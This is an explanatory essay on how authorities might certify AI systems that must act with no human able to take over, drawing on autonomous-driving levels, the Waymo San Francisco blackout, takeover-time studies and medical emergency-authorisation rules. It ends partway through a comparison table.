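# Certifying AI Systems That Must Act Without a Human Fallback

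## What it means for an AI system to have no human to fall back on

An AI system has no human fallback if, when it meets a situation it cannot handle, nobody can take control or decide in its place in time to change the outcome. Cars, aircraft and weapons already contain software that must sometimes act without a human fallback, and some authority has to decide whether to allow it. Authorities usually decide through certification, in which a competent body examines the system and formally finds that it meets stated requirements for a stated use. Certification developed around machines with a person in charge and is poorly suited to systems without one.

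On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure, and Garmin's Autoland system chose an airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there and landed it. This was the first time Autoland had done so in service, as the aviation news outlet AIN reported in *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system engaged.

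A power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the street. The cars can cross a dark junction on their own, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that these requests had created a backlog. The taxis were left waiting for people who could not answer in time, unlike the aircraft, which carried two people who could have taken over but did not need to.

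### Why safety rules assume a person

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes traditional safety engineering as dependent on deterministic behaviour, which makes testing meaningful, on operating conditions that engineers can define in advance, and on a responsible human operator as a fallback. The operator handles whatever the designers did not foresee. If engineers can hand every unusual situation to a driver or a pilot, they have to show only that the machine handles the ordinary ones and notices the rest. Without an operator, they must also show that the machine can handle the unusual situations.

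Machine learning makes that proof harder. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group of mostly aerospace, rail and car companies, identifies two differences from conventional software. Learning algorithms are stochastic, and data rather than written instructions determine what the finished component does. An inspector therefore cannot tell from reading the program how it will behave in cases missing from the training data. Rueß and Burton point out that engineers turn to AI mainly where they cannot know the full operating conditions in advance, and conclude that established standards such as DO-178C for aviation software and ISO 26262 for cars do not readily carry over to AI.

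### Five ways to lose the human fallback

The person can be missing for at least five reasons. They are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes there is no human fallback because a person cannot react in time. Automatic emergency braking, which Rueß and Burton use as their running example, overrides the driver when it detects an imminent collision, and it has to work faster than any human can respond. Even an alert driver with both hands on the wheel cannot serve as a fallback, and a wrongly triggered stop can itself cause severe harm.

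A lost link has the same effect over a longer period. If an enemy jams the radio signal to a military drone, its operator cannot intervene, however alert and qualified. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, treat denied or disrupted connectivity as a condition to design for, and warn that developers of civilian technology never had to anticipate it. A working link can also be too slow. Radio signals to a spacecraft landing on an asteroid can take many minutes, so controllers on Earth would learn of a bad descent only after it had ended.

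A system may also have no human to fall back on because the human is incapacitated. Autoland exists for cases such as a pilot fainting while flying alone with passengers. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it engages by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for a certain time. More than 1,700 aircraft in service have it, by Garmin's count in Sweeney and Ali (2025), *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*. The software has to infer the incapacity, though, and on the Denver flight its automatic radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation" when neither pilot was incapacitated.

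People may also be present, conscious and in contact but have neither the qualifications nor the means to do the job. A common example is a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international standard from ISO and SAE International, states that passengers are neither drivers nor people the system may rely on as a fallback.

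In the San Francisco case, each taxi had a human fallback, but too many asked for help at once. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, until requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Even a skilled team falls behind if it can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

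Emergency braking never has a human fallback when it acts, so its designers can plan for this from the start. In the other cases, a human is available at some times and not at others. Overload is the hardest of these cases for a certifier. I would not expect a test of a single car to reveal it, because nothing is wrong with any single car.

These absences can also occur together. A power cut that darkens traffic lights, for example, may also disable phone masts. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that lost cellular service had cut the taxis off from their remote staff, though Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog.

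### Level 3, level 4 and the safe stop

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for describing whether a system has a human to fall back on. The ISO and SAE taxonomy, which is technically equivalent to SAE J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The relevant boundary here is between levels 3 and 4.

A level 3 system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed and permitted to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. When something fails, or the car is about to leave that domain, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A "fallback-ready user" must then take over. A level 4 system needs no such user because it must be able to bring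 the car to a safe stop by itself. Its makers may even prevent the human from taking over if that reduces the risk of a crash.

A car that can pull over by itself when the shoulder is empty, but needs its user when there is no shoulder, is still level 3 because its ability is only partial. The levels also describe the role the design gives a person, regardless of what that person is actually doing. In the taxonomy's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback.

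In the taxonomy, "fallback" means the response itself, whether a person or the machine makes it. Here, "human fallback" means the person, including someone who can decide what the machine does but can't operate it. For example, EU rules allow a "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, or to tell the car to stop, but not to drive it. This operator is a human fallback if they answer in time.

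A system's mitigated risk condition is the stable, lower-risk state it reaches when it cannot continue. For a car this is normally a stop. The older name is "minimal risk condition", but drafters at the United Nations are moving away from such terms. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate, since a stopped car can still be in a bad place. *ADS* (2026), a proposal by the engineering association SAE on the UN draft's reporting rules, notes that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe location, and that the draft does not define such a location. The draft is not yet law, but under the procedure set out by the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting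 parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops when something goes wrong, as a lift does. A fail-operational system must keep working because stopping is dangerous. Many systems need some of both. If a level 4 car loses its main electrical supply, it may have to run on a backup source just long enough to stop.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

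A Level 4 automated vehicle handles the absence of a driver by stopping safely. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent until it reaches a runway, and a patient who is dying without treatment has none at all. In such cases, a system that does nothing leaves people exposed to the danger they were already in, so refusing to let it act also harms people. This harm is harder to see than the harm from a malfunction, because nobody investigates the absence of a device.

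The lack of a human fallback does not by itself justify permitting a device. A bad device can kill people who would have lived without it, and any manufacturer can make its product look good by claiming that the only alternative is nothing, when often there is another, such as a second radio link or more staff on the night shift. But where the human really is absent, regulators can't rely on their usual comparison with human performance. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN draft requires automated driving to be at least as good as a "competent and careful human driver", and the European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle. Such comparisons don't work where no human is available, because a device that makes worse decisions than a doctor could still save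 lives in a room that no doctor can reach.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The UN draft requires manufacturers to submit one. For a system with no human fallback, the manufacturer must also argue in the safety case that nobody can take over in time and that acting is better than not acting.

When the evidence for those claims falls short of what certification requires, an authority may consider emergency authorisation, which temporarily permits a system's use because the authority judges that waiting would be worse. "Emergency" here refers to the reason for accepting less evidence. A system built for emergencies can still go through ordinary certification, as the King Air's Autoland installation had.

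Emergency medicine is the natural comparison because doctors have faced the same problem for decades. An unconscious patient may need a promising but unproven treatment and die before the proof is available. Written rules therefore permit unproven treatments under certain conditions, including requirements on consent and on how the permission ends. Adapting these rules is better than starting from nothing, but the comparison is imperfect. Each dose of a drug is meant to be the same, whereas an update can change a device's behaviour overnight, and one flaw can affect every copy of the software at once.

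### An invented example: the remote stations

In an invented example, doctors direct care at a group of remote stations by satellite link and handle 2,000 emergencies a year. The link fails in 2% of them, or 40 a year, and nobody on site is qualified to decide on treatment. A device could then decide alone whether to give a drug. Half the patients need the drug, which cuts their risk of death from 20% to 8%, but it kills 10% of those who receive it without needing it. To keep the sums simple, we assume that patients who neither need nor receive the drug survive.

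Of the 40 patients, 20 need the drug. Without it, 20% of those 20 die, or 4 a year. A perfect device would treat exactly those 20, and 8% of them would still die, an average of 1.6 a year. Compared with doing nothing, a device could therefore save at most 2.4 lives a year. A device that got every case wrong would prevent none of the 4 deaths and cause 2 more among the patients who didn't need the drug.

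In the other 1,960 emergencies, the doctor on the line is the human fallback, so there is no justification for letting the device decide anything. In the 40 without a doctor on the line, the device has no mitigated risk condition to retreat to, because one in five patients who need the drug will die if it is withheld.

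## Checking that the human fallback is really absent

A company can gain from misdescribing the human fallback in either direction. If it wants ordinary certification, it does well to claim that a person is standing by, because it then has less to prove about the machine. If it wants permission on weaker evidence, it does better to claim that nobody is. An assessor therefore needs a test that does not rest on the applicant's own description. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

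1. Can the system reach a person?
2. Can that person understand the situation in the time available?
3. Can they act on what they understand?
4. Can they serve every system that may ask at once?

A human fallback exists only if the answer to all four questions is yes. One definite no shows that the fallback is absent, but only in the situation the assessor examined, which for the hypothetical remote stations is a failed satellite link.

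### Reaching a person

The assessor has to check the link under the conditions in which the system will need it. A test on an ordinary afternoon does little to predict what happens in a power cut that also disables phone masts. After the San Francisco blackout, the legal scholar Smith wondered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether Waymo's cars could switch between several cellular networks or use something other than cellular service.

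Companies tend to describe their remote links by speed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collected answers from seven American driverless-vehicle companies. The average one-way delays ran from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. Such delays matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but most remote staff only answer questions. In that role, most of the delay comes from waiting for a free person and from the time that person needs to understand the situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, so they start each case without having seen what led up to it.

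### Understanding the situation in time

Most of the evidence on how long people need to take back control comes from drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the quickest response took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Drivers occupied with another task were slower and varied more. People given the same instruction can therefore differ widely in how long they take, but these drivers had no reason to hurry, so the result does not show that anyone would take 25.7 seconds to avoid a crash.

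*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. In an analysis of 520 takeover cases that the review draws on, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

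Some drivers respond much more slowly than the average of 2.72 seconds, and Liang and colleagues caution that a warning period based on the average leaves them without enough time. Even when a car gives ten seconds' warning, an assessor should ask what share of drivers would miss the deadline. The review found that a longer warning improves results when it gives drivers some time to spare but worsens them when it gives far too much, partly because people can take a very early request for a false alarm.

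A driver who has started to take over may not yet have control of the car. In the 540 samples in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. Some researchers cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers in certain situations could hardly stabilise the car, and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking them.

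Evidence from real roads suggests the same conclusion. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied drivers using assistance systems that they were supposed to supervise throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the smallest time-to-collision (the time until impact at the current closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. This doesn't prove that the handover made things worse, since drivers often step in because a gap is shrinking, and braking takes a moment to work. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. A certifier who assumes that the car is safe at the moment of handover is therefore assuming it too early,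 even when the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

Sleep makes the problem much worse. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 people who napped in a simulator after sleeping about four hours the night before. When woken, they had 30 seconds to take over. After waking from deeper sleep, participants had faster heartbeats while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, and they made more driving errors. A driver in this state might press the button on time and still be unfit to drive. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In a 2011 Air Canada incident that injured seven passengers, the first officer had gone back to work less than a minute after waking.

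Pilots who are fully awake can also fail to respond as a certifier expects. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the crew, and the safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it immediately. After two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It found that the crews, who faced several alarms at once, had not responded as assumed. The NTSB asked for standard methods of validating assumptions about pilots and for assessments that take all the alerts into account. Assessors of AI systems can reasonably ask for the same. If an applicant's argument depends on a person reacting within ten seconds, the assessor should see people do it with the other alarms sounding.

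### Having the power to act

An operator can fully understand a problem and still be unable to do anything about it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, and separates those that keep an operator informed from those that give the operator control. A supplier can meet every requirement of the first kind with a good dashboard, so the assessor needs to find out which commands the operator can give and whether the machine will carry them out.

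Waymo's remote assistants offer advice that the car can use or reject. That protects passengers from a bad suggestion, but Smith points out that it could also leave a car stuck if it rejects every suggestion. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, and firefighters then have to move it themselves.

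Cars can't be relied on to reject bad advice either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. So an assessor should test whether the car follows bad advice as well as whether it refuses good advice.

### Oversight on paper

Many organisations answer all these questions by pointing to a named supervisor. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such a supervisor is often a poor fallback. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a process where almost nothing happens, which people do badly after about half an hour, and step in when something unusual goes wrong.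 By then their manual skills have faded from lack of use. On this account, improving the automation can make the fallback worse, because the operator gets less practice and meets only the hardest cases.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame even though that operator had little control over the outcome. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A company therefore has a reason to keep a human operator whether or not that person can help.

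Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight assigned to them, and that requiring it gives false reassurance and makes flawed software easier to adopt. He proposes requiring agencies to show that the oversight works before they rely on it. His evidence comes from settings such as courts and welfare offices, where officials usually have minutes or days to decide, and people would probably do no better with ten seconds.

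Writers on "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, arrive at similar conditions. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say it requires a person to understand how the system decides and to have a working means of intervening, and they cite a definition that also requires enough time to choose. The fourth question is missing from this list. All three conditions can hold when an operator oversees one machine but fail when the same operator oversees a thousand.

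### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights began to fail around noon. That day Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals, treating them as four-way stops, but Waymo did not say how many of those crossings a remote worker had confirmed.

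The surge in confirmation requests began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. One of its managers later told the city that the company had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said in The Voice of San Francisco that trouble with the cars had begun sooner, "almost immediately".

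Waymo at first treated the number of stoppages as confidential, then disclosed it. Its regulatory filing lists 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One car could stop several times, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the filing, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't measure the full effect of the backlog.

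According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

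Philip Koopman, a driverless-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Smith also suspected that the company handled the queue of requests poorly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in the wrong order could free a car that still had nowhere to go. He added that a car that merely pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for advice arguably belongs at level 3, since a level 4 car must reach safety without a person.

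Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when its fleet was small. It says the rule worked during smaller outages but had not yet been adjusted for its current fleet size. The company has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, a product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers. After Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked for state standards for emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

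The regional marker mostly reduces the need for a human fallback rather than making more human help available. That may well be the right fix, but it also removes a check that the company once thought necessary, so more now depends on the evidence that cars can cross dark junctions unaided.

### How a small team fails a large fleet

An invented example shows how quickly most of a fleet can end up waiting for help. A thousand cars each need one minute of help after every ten minutes of driving, and each car stands still until it has been helped. Fifteen operators can clear 15 requests a minute.

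Without a queue, each car would complete a cycle in 11 minutes and the fleet would send about 91 requests a minute. The operators can answer only 15, so the queue grows until most of the fleet is waiting and the cars still moving send only 15 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer about every 67 minutes (1,000/15). It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 57, or 85% of the time. At any moment, about 150 cars are moving and 850 are blocking the road.

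The same 15 people would have been enough on a normal day. If each car needed help after every 100 minutes of driving, the fleet would send about ten requests a minute, and five operators would be idle on average. The shortage of operators comes when one event makes every car need help more often at the same time, and an assessor would find no sign of it in the records of normal days.

The company has three options, and it can calculate the size of each beforehand. It can have about 91 operators available, plus a margin because requests arrive unevenly. It can withdraw cars until about 165 remain on the road, which the team can handle. Or it can change the cars so that each drives at least 66 minutes between requests. A company that has none of these ready has no human fallback for a blackout, however good its operators are.

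Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real fleets. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, the team could keep up only if each car requested help no more than about once every 43 minutes. Outsiders don't know whether the cars stay within that limit, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars request help. An assessor should not accept that refusal, because answering the fourth question requires the request rate both on a normal day and in the worst event the company can reasonably foresee. That includes a power cut, since "California loses power all the time," as the robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Axios.

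### When the operator created the absence

A human fallback can be absent for reasons beyond anyone's control, such as the radio delay to an asteroid or a pilot fainting while flying alone. It can also be absent because of a decision. A company may run its night shift with too few people, or buy one communications link where two were available. Nobody answers during the emergency in either case, and the harder problem is whether both should qualify for easier approval.

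The main objection is about incentives. If a hospital could dismiss its night doctors and then obtain a device on weaker evidence because no doctor is present at night, regulators would be rewarding it for removing the safeguard. The hospital would save money while its patients bore the risk of the less-tested device. Competitors that kept their staff would face higher costs and a stricter standard. Medicine's rules for unproven treatments address a similar problem by requiring that no adequate alternative exist, and a doctor the hospital could rehire is an alternative.

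On the other hand, refusing a patient a device that would probably help her punishes her for someone else's decision to cut staff. It is also hard to separate chosen absences from unavoidable ones. Almost any absence could be ended with enough money, even at remote stations, where the operator could in principle post a doctor to every site. A poor rural clinic that has advertised for a night doctor for two years has hardly chosen to go without one. And money spent on a standby who is rarely needed might save more lives elsewhere.

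The argument from incentives should usually take priority, because an approval rule affects what operators do next year as well as what happens tonight. The assessor can still give weight to the patient's needs by asking what restoring the fallback would require and how long it would take. If the operator could restore it within weeks at a cost similar to that of the device, its absence should not count in the device's favour. If restoring it would take a year, a short-term approval tied to a dated restoration plan is easier to defend than a refusal or an open-ended approval. If the operator has tried to restore the fallback and failed, as the clinic has, the assessor can accept that it is absent. Someone other than the applicant should judge the cost of restoration, since the applicant will tend to judge it to be high.

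A restored human fallback has to pass the same four questions. Hiring one exhausted supervisor for 300 machines would satisfy a rule that requires a human, but the supervisor would mostly be there to take the blame for failures.

At the invented stations, the obvious candidate is a second satellite link. Suppose it also fails in 2% of emergencies and the two links fail independently. Both would then be down in 0.04% of the 2,000 emergencies a year, so the stations would have no link in 0.8 emergencies a year instead of 40. If the doctors decide correctly, the second link would save about 2.35 lives a year, compared with 2.4 for a perfect device, and nobody would have to prove that a new machine can make medical decisions. Adding a perfect device as well would save only about one more life every 21 years.

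But links often fail together. If half the storms that take out the first link also take out the second, 20 emergencies a year remain without a doctor, and a perfect device could still save 1.2 lives a year. Before starting work on the device, the assessor therefore needs the station operator's records of why the link failed each time.

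## How medicine permits unproven treatments in emergencies

Once an assessor has confirmed that no human can take over from an AI system, an authority must still decide whether to permit the system on incomplete evidence. In medicine, most decisions about whether to permit a treatment on incomplete evidence follow one of five routes, which range from one doctor treating one patient to a government vaccinating a whole country.

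Each route is an exception to normal approval, in which a company tests a new drug on animals, then on healthy volunteers to look for toxicity, then on patients to measure safety and effectiveness. The company sends the results to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may sell the drug only if the regulator approves it.

### Emergency use authorization

With an emergency use authorization (EUA), the FDA can permit an unapproved drug, vaccine or device, or a new use of an approved one. The steps come from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*:

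1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. It may threaten the public at home, the armed forces or public health. Formally identifying such an agent as a "material threat" also counts.
2. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations.
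3. The FDA checks four criteria. The agent must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against that disease. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. And there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.
4. The FDA sets conditions. As far as the emergency allows, doctors and patients must learn the product's main risks and how much remains unknown, and patients must learn that they may refuse it. The manufacturer must keep records, and the FDA lays down how to report harms.
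5. The authorisation lasts until the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the permission. If it lasts more than a year, the government must explain to the manufacturer in writing what stands in the way of normal approval and what both sides will do about it.

The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) describes "may be effective" as a standard that requires less evidence than approval does. Officials weigh whatever evidence exists, including laboratory and animal studies. The criterion about alternatives can be met even when an approved drug exists. The drug counts as unavailable if there is too little of it, and it can count as inadequate if it comes only as a tablet and some patients cannot swallow.

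The FDA can grant an emergency use authorization (EUA) before an emergency happens, because some attacks would leave only hours to hand out a drug. It expects only fairly mature products to qualify for advance authorization, except in the most catastrophic scenarios. This is the closest match for an AI system, since nobody can apply to a regulator in the minutes after a satellite link fails. A regulator that decides months ahead can also reasonably ask for more evidence, because it has time to wait for it.

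### From the anthrax letters to "EUA plus"

A note to the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products* shows that an early version of this power covered only military emergencies. Congress widened it after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *From 9/11 to COVID-19* (2021), the lawmakers who passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 were thinking of bioterrorism, not a natural pandemic.

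The idea of early access was older. In the late 1980s, some AIDS patients could not tolerate the existing medicines. Anthony Fauci, then a senior government scientist, proposed a "parallel track" that would give them an experimental drug while its trials continued. The FDA adopted the plan.

The FDA issued 22 emergency use authorisations (EUAs) during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and nearly 400 in the first year of COVID-19. In that year it both lowered and raised its threshold for authorisation. Tests for the virus were scarce in spring 2020, so it authorised whole categories and let products reach the market before reviewing each one. It accepted that some tests would be unreliable because it judged that a shortage would be worse.

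The FDA required stronger evidence for COVID-19 vaccines than for tests, although the same statutory standard, "may be effective", applied to both. The vaccines would go to more people, and each healthy recipient had more to lose. The agency had also never granted an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a brand-new vaccine. Officials therefore committed to a stricter review, which became known as "EUA plus". In October 2020 they asked manufacturers for data from large trials with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose.

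At the invented stations, half the patients are like those healthy people, because they do not need the drug and can only be harmed by it, while the other half are like patients with no alternative. The device has to tell the two groups apart, so an authority choosing a threshold has to consider the patients the drug could harm as well as those it could save.

Flexible thresholds also leave room for political pressure. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, days after President Trump endorsed it for COVID-19, and revoked the permission months later.

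### Expanded access for a single patient

Expanded access lets a seriously ill patient take an investigational drug when no satisfactory treatment is left and the patient cannot join a trial. Under FDA rules, the patient's doctor must judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease. The manufacturer must also agree to supply the drug, which no law requires it to do. The FDA then checks that the potential benefit justifies the risk and that supplying the drug will not delay the trials needed for approval. An ethics board reviews the plan, and the patient consents.

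In an emergency, the FDA can agree to an unproven treatment by telephone. The doctor then has five working days to notify the ethics board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork. Permission usually covers one course of treatment, after which the doctor reports the results, including any harm.

Expanded access can permit treatment on thin evidence because it relies heavily on the doctor, who knows the patient, monitors the drug's effects and can stop the treatment. A station without a communications link has nobody in that role. Although a manufacturer may find that the story of one dying patient is its most persuasive argument, expanded access is therefore a poor model for a system without a human fallback.

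Since 2018, a separate "Right to Try" law has let some patients obtain experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. The manufacturer sends the FDA a yearly summary of doses, patients, uses and known serious harms. But the FDA can use a patient's outcome against the drug only if that outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety or the manufacturer asks the FDA to consider it. Under a similar law for AI, the public would lose much of what it should get in return for accepting weaker evidence.

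### Emergency research without prior consent

Doctors cannot learn how to treat cardiac arrest or severe head injury if they may study only patients who can sign a form. In the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the agency created what it called a "narrow exception" for such research. The conditions are in section 50.24 of its regulations, which the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives in full. An ethics board, with the agreement of a doctor who has no other part in the study, must find that:

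- the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and only a study can settle what works;
- the patients cannot consent, treatment must start before researchers can get consent from a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance;
- taking part could benefit the patients directly, animal and other preclinical studies support that hope, and the risks are reasonable;
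- the study could not practicably go ahead if it needed consent from everyone.

Researchers must also define the therapeutic window, the period in which the treatment can still work, and commit to trying to reach a representative or relative during that time. They must consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. The sponsor must file a separate application with the FDA even if it already has permission to study the same product, so it cannot use an amendment to enroll patients without their consent.

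This route exists to produce evidence, and the study may even compare the treatment with a placebo. An equivalent study at the invented stations would have the device act in a random half of the link failures and stay silent in the rest. About 10% of patients would die in the silent group, compared with 4% in a group treated by a perfect device. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 560 patients, which would take 14 years at 40 failures a year. The study would therefore be impractical even if a rule permitted it, and an imperfect device would take even longer to assess.

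### The WHO framework that came out of Ebola

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 killed a large share of those infected, and no treatment had been proven to work. The World Health Organization (WHO) convened an ethics panel to consider whether doctors could use experimental treatments. WHO (2014) reported that the panel concluded this could be ethical, and agreed unanimously that there was also a moral duty to evaluate the treatments in the best trials possible. The resulting framework is called "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI. It is ethical guidance for governments and doctors and has no legal force of its own.

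*Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) lists the 12 criteria of the current version. A competent authority must have declared a public health emergency. National authorities must then find that no satisfactory proven treatment exists and that a trial cannot start immediately, for example because the outbreak has overwhelmed hospitals. A scientific committee must find support from at least laboratory or animal studies and a favourable balance of risks and benefits. An ethics committee reviews the plan. Doctors may never waive consent, though a representative can give it for a patient who cannot. Doctors must monitor patients and share the data.

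Mastroleo and colleagues describe the framework as a bridge to research. Permission should be temporary and come with a plan for moving patients into trials or ordinary care. They worry that once doctors use a treatment widely, a proper trial becomes difficult or impossible, and doctors may keep using it even if it does not work.

Doctors first gave the Ebola treatment ZMapp to people on laboratory and animal evidence alone, and this has been cited as an example of acceptable emergency use. The BCG tuberculosis vaccine did not meet the standard for emergency use against COVID-19. Countries that gave it to newborns had reported fewer COVID-19 cases, but many other differences between countries could explain that, and diverting doses could have left babies without protection against tuberculosis.

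The framework is meant as a middle ground between care and research, but Schaefer (2024) argues that monitored emergency use is research. The label matters because research brings stricter duties. An AI company that collects data from every emergency could face the same argument.

### Conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union

The European route is closer to ordinary approval. Under Regulation (EC) No 507/2006, this route is open to medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and public health threats. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) must find that the benefits outweigh the risks on the data so far, that the medicine meets an unmet need, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and that the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of not yet having those data. The European Commission then grants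 the authorisation.

The authorisation lasts one year and is renewable. In return, the company must complete specified studies, and it can receive a standard authorisation once the data are comprehensive. The first COVID-19 vaccine reached Europeans this way in December 2020, the same month the FDA permitted it under an EUA.

### Comparing the five routes

| Route | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Consent | Duration | Duty to collect data |
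|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency use authorization | Declared emergency, actual or potential, and no adequate alternative | Reasonable belief that the product "may be effective"; benefits outweigh risks | Health secretary declares; FDA authorises | Recipients learn they may refuse, where practicable | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | Records and reports of harm; FDA may demand more |
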